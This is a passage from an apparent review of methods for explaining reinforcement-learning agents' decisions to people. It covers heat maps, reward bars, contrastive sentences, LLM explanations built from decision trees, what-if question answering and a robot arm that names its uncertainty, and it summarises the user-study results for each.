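Many participants found the heat maps hard to interpret. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its map was bright in many places, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. The maps also failed to distinguish between some of an agent's possible actions, so they are poor at explaining why the agent went left and not right.

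In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves about equally well from heat maps of objects and from plain screenshots.

### Bars that show the trade-off

Reward bars fill some of the gap that heat maps leave. The agent learns a separate value for each type of reward, and the bars show what it expects to gain or lose of each type after each action. For the delivery robot at the fork, they would look like this:

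| | Mud | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Detour | 0 | −7 | −7 |

An observer can see from the bars that the robot accepts a loss of 2 on steps to avoid a loss of 3 on mud.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested ways to explain an agent's decisions in a simple strategy game. They divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. One group saw only the agent's actions, while the others also saw heat maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

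Only the group that saw both reward bars and heat maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw just its actions (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and heat maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086).

The formats drew attention to different things. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen heat maps. The results for prediction were less clear and varied greatly from one decision to the next.

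After Huber's results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the heat maps on clips with reward bars, on the grounds that heat maps had proved inadequate.

### Sentences that name the alternative

A robot can also describe a trade-off in words. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method that fills in a fixed template with an alternative plan, what it would improve and worsen, and why the agent rejected it. On the one-patch map, the delivery robot would say, "I could save two steps by going straight. However, I would cross mud once. I decided against it because saving two steps is not worth a mud crossing."

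For each objective, the planner looks for an alternative plan that improves it by at least a set amount while doing as well as possible on the others. This minimum keeps the planner from presenting an alternative almost identical to the chosen plan. If no plan could improve an objective, the planner reports that its value is already the best possible.

The sentence about mud conveys the same inequality as the one-patch demonstration, w_mud ≤ 2·w_step, but it also states the comparison and the numbers. An observer who watches the demonstration has to think of the straight route unaided. For the two-patch map, a second sentence could give the other limit by stating that avoiding the mud is not worth four extra steps.

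The template doesn't model what the observer expected. Its alternatives are the ones that best illustrate the objectives, so the explanation may answer a question the observer didn't have. Lee's counterfactual method starts from the path the observer probably expects but doesn't put the comparison into words. An agent could combine the two by using the expected path as the alternative in the template's sentence.

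In the user study by Sukkerd and colleagues, a robot had to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas. Participants received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. All participants saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three contrastive explanations, with pictures of the alternative plans.

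The analysis covered 297 answers from 99 people. The explanations raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The statistical model implies the following accuracy for a typical participant:

| | Plan and its values only | With contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan was the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better plan existed | 44% | 75% |

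People were about as confident when a better plan existed as when none did (p = 0.89), so those without explanations often approved the wrong plan without noticing a problem.

This is good evidence that naming alternatives helps people check a plan. It is less informative about whether they understood the robot's priorities well enough to predict its choices in other situations, because a participant who saw an alternative could multiply its gains and losses by the listed prices to find out whether it was cheaper. The control group also saw no demonstrations of the robot's other choices, so the study does not show whether people learn more from a written explanation than from a well-chosen example.

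### Explanations written by language models

A template can only express the comparisons that its designer planned for. A language model can write about any behaviour, but it may invent a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the agent. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, reduce this risk by first turning the agent's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. The method has three steps:

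1. Train the tree to copy the agent's actions, including in situations that the tree itself runs into when it makes mistakes.
2. For the action that needs explaining, extract the path of questions and answers that leads to it.
3. Give this path to a language model, with a description of the task and some examples, and ask for an explanation.

The main test used a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An engineer who walks east past some rubble might be exploring every room before clearing anything, or heading for other rubble. The decision path can show which. If its conditions are only about unexplored rooms, the engineer is exploring.

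For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model either samples of the agent's behaviour or no information about its behaviour. An expert then checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination, in situations that fitted both strategies.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Strategy identified: agent clears rubble first | Strategy identified: agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
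| Samples of behaviour | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as a rescuer, whatever it was doing. The samples of behaviour were a kind of demonstration, but nobody had chosen them to contradict this expectation.

Decision paths also led to far fewer invented facts. However, they cover only the current action. When an agent that clears rubble first was about to reach its immediate goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action in 40 per cent of cases from the path-based explanation and 75 per cent from the sample-based one.

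Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with explanations based on decision paths as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on samples, so the sample-based explanations appear to have been worse than none. People did about as well with the decision-path explanations as with those written by a human expert.

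Readers were poor judges of what helped them. They showed no significant preference between path-based and sample-based explanations, although they predicted much better with one kind than with the other. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but might be valid for a different strategy. The passages they marked as false were also not significantly related to the facts the model had invented.

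The four language models in these tests are several generations old, and newer ones may hallucinate less. But when the observed behaviour fits two strategies, even a better model's explanation would be a guess. The tree also only approximates the agent, so an explanation can describe the tree accurately and still be wrong about the agent. The method needs inputs already organised into features, which rules out agents that work from raw images.

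### Answering "what if" questions

If the observer can ask about an alternative directly, the agent doesn't have to guess which one they have in mind. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that answers such questions about a controller for four connected water tanks. One language model interprets the question and selects a tool, others write and check any code it needs, and another explains the result. The system handles three kinds of alternative:

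- A different action: what if the pump had stayed at a certain voltage for a few minutes?
- A different style: what if the controller had been more cautious?
- A different policy: what if a simple on-off switch had run the pumps?

For the second kind, the system turns words into a number, α, and recalculates each action:

new action = previous new action + α · (original action − previous new action)

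Suppose the controller raised a pump's voltage from 5 to 7 volts. A cautious version with α = 0.5 would raise it to 6, and an aggressive one with α = 1.5 would raise it to 8. The system then simulates the water levels and rewards under the alternative and compares them with the original.

With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7 per cent of questions to the right tool. Kim and colleagues also report that checking and correcting the code kept failures to a minimum, and they assessed the written answers qualitatively. None of these evaluations tested whether engineers could better predict the controller's behaviour after a conversation with the system. The system also needs a simulator, and it can't help observers who don't realise they have misunderstood something.

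### Naming what the robot is unsure about

The robot-arm study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) comes closest to directly comparing words with behaviour. The arm carries a mug and should keep it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. It learns this from human demonstrations, and the method identifies features that vary widely across them. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else.

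Twelve people each taught the arm under three conditions. The arm asked for more demonstrations without comment, performed the movement that its current reward function favoured before asking, or stated which feature it was unsure about. In this experiment, the statement always named the correct feature. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the arm's learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements.

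| What the arm did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed its current movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The statement did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but much of its advantage came from how the algorithm used people's demonstrations. After naming a feature, the algorithm gave more weight to that part of the demonstrations, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. Without the extra weight, the average change after a statement was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the algorithm applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between them were not significant.

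The statement did influence what people tried to teach. They mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the arm's movement often concentrated on the wrong feature. Average workload was slightly lower after a statement (25.6) than after a movement (28.3), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Five people preferred the statement, five preferred the movement and two preferred neither. One who preferred the movement said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

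The study measured the quality of people's corrections, not how well they could predict the arm's behaviour. Hearing that the arm is unsure about the laptop helps someone decide what to teach, but seeing it move would be more useful for predicting how close to the laptop it will pass. The arm also showed only one run of its current behaviour, and did not choose a situation where that run would be most revealing. A demonstration chosen to expose the arm's mistake about the laptop might have directed people's attention as well as the statement did.

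### Which format suits which question

Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. Observers ask questions at all three levels, and the studies above support different formats for different questions.

| The observer's question | Most suitable format | Closest comparison with behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input does the agent use? | Heat map, followed by a test | The same clips with and without heat maps |
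| Why this plan and not another? | Contrastive sentence or reward bars | For sentences, a single plan with its values; for bars, the agent's actions |
| What will it do next? | Explanation based on a decision path | Predictions made before reading the explanation |
| What would happen if it acted differently? | Simulated alternative | None |
| What should I teach it? | Statement of what it is unsure about | One run of its current behaviour |
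| What will it do on an unfamiliar map? | Chosen demonstrations with tests | Fixed demonstrations without tests |

The evidence for this division is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments compared heat maps or written explanations with demonstrations chosen to contradict the observer's expectations. A direct test could use the two mud maps. One group would watch the robot's two paths, another would read the two sentences about what each path avoided, and a third would do both. All three groups would then predict the robot's path on new maps, which would show whether people learn more when they are told the alternative or when they have to think of it themselves.
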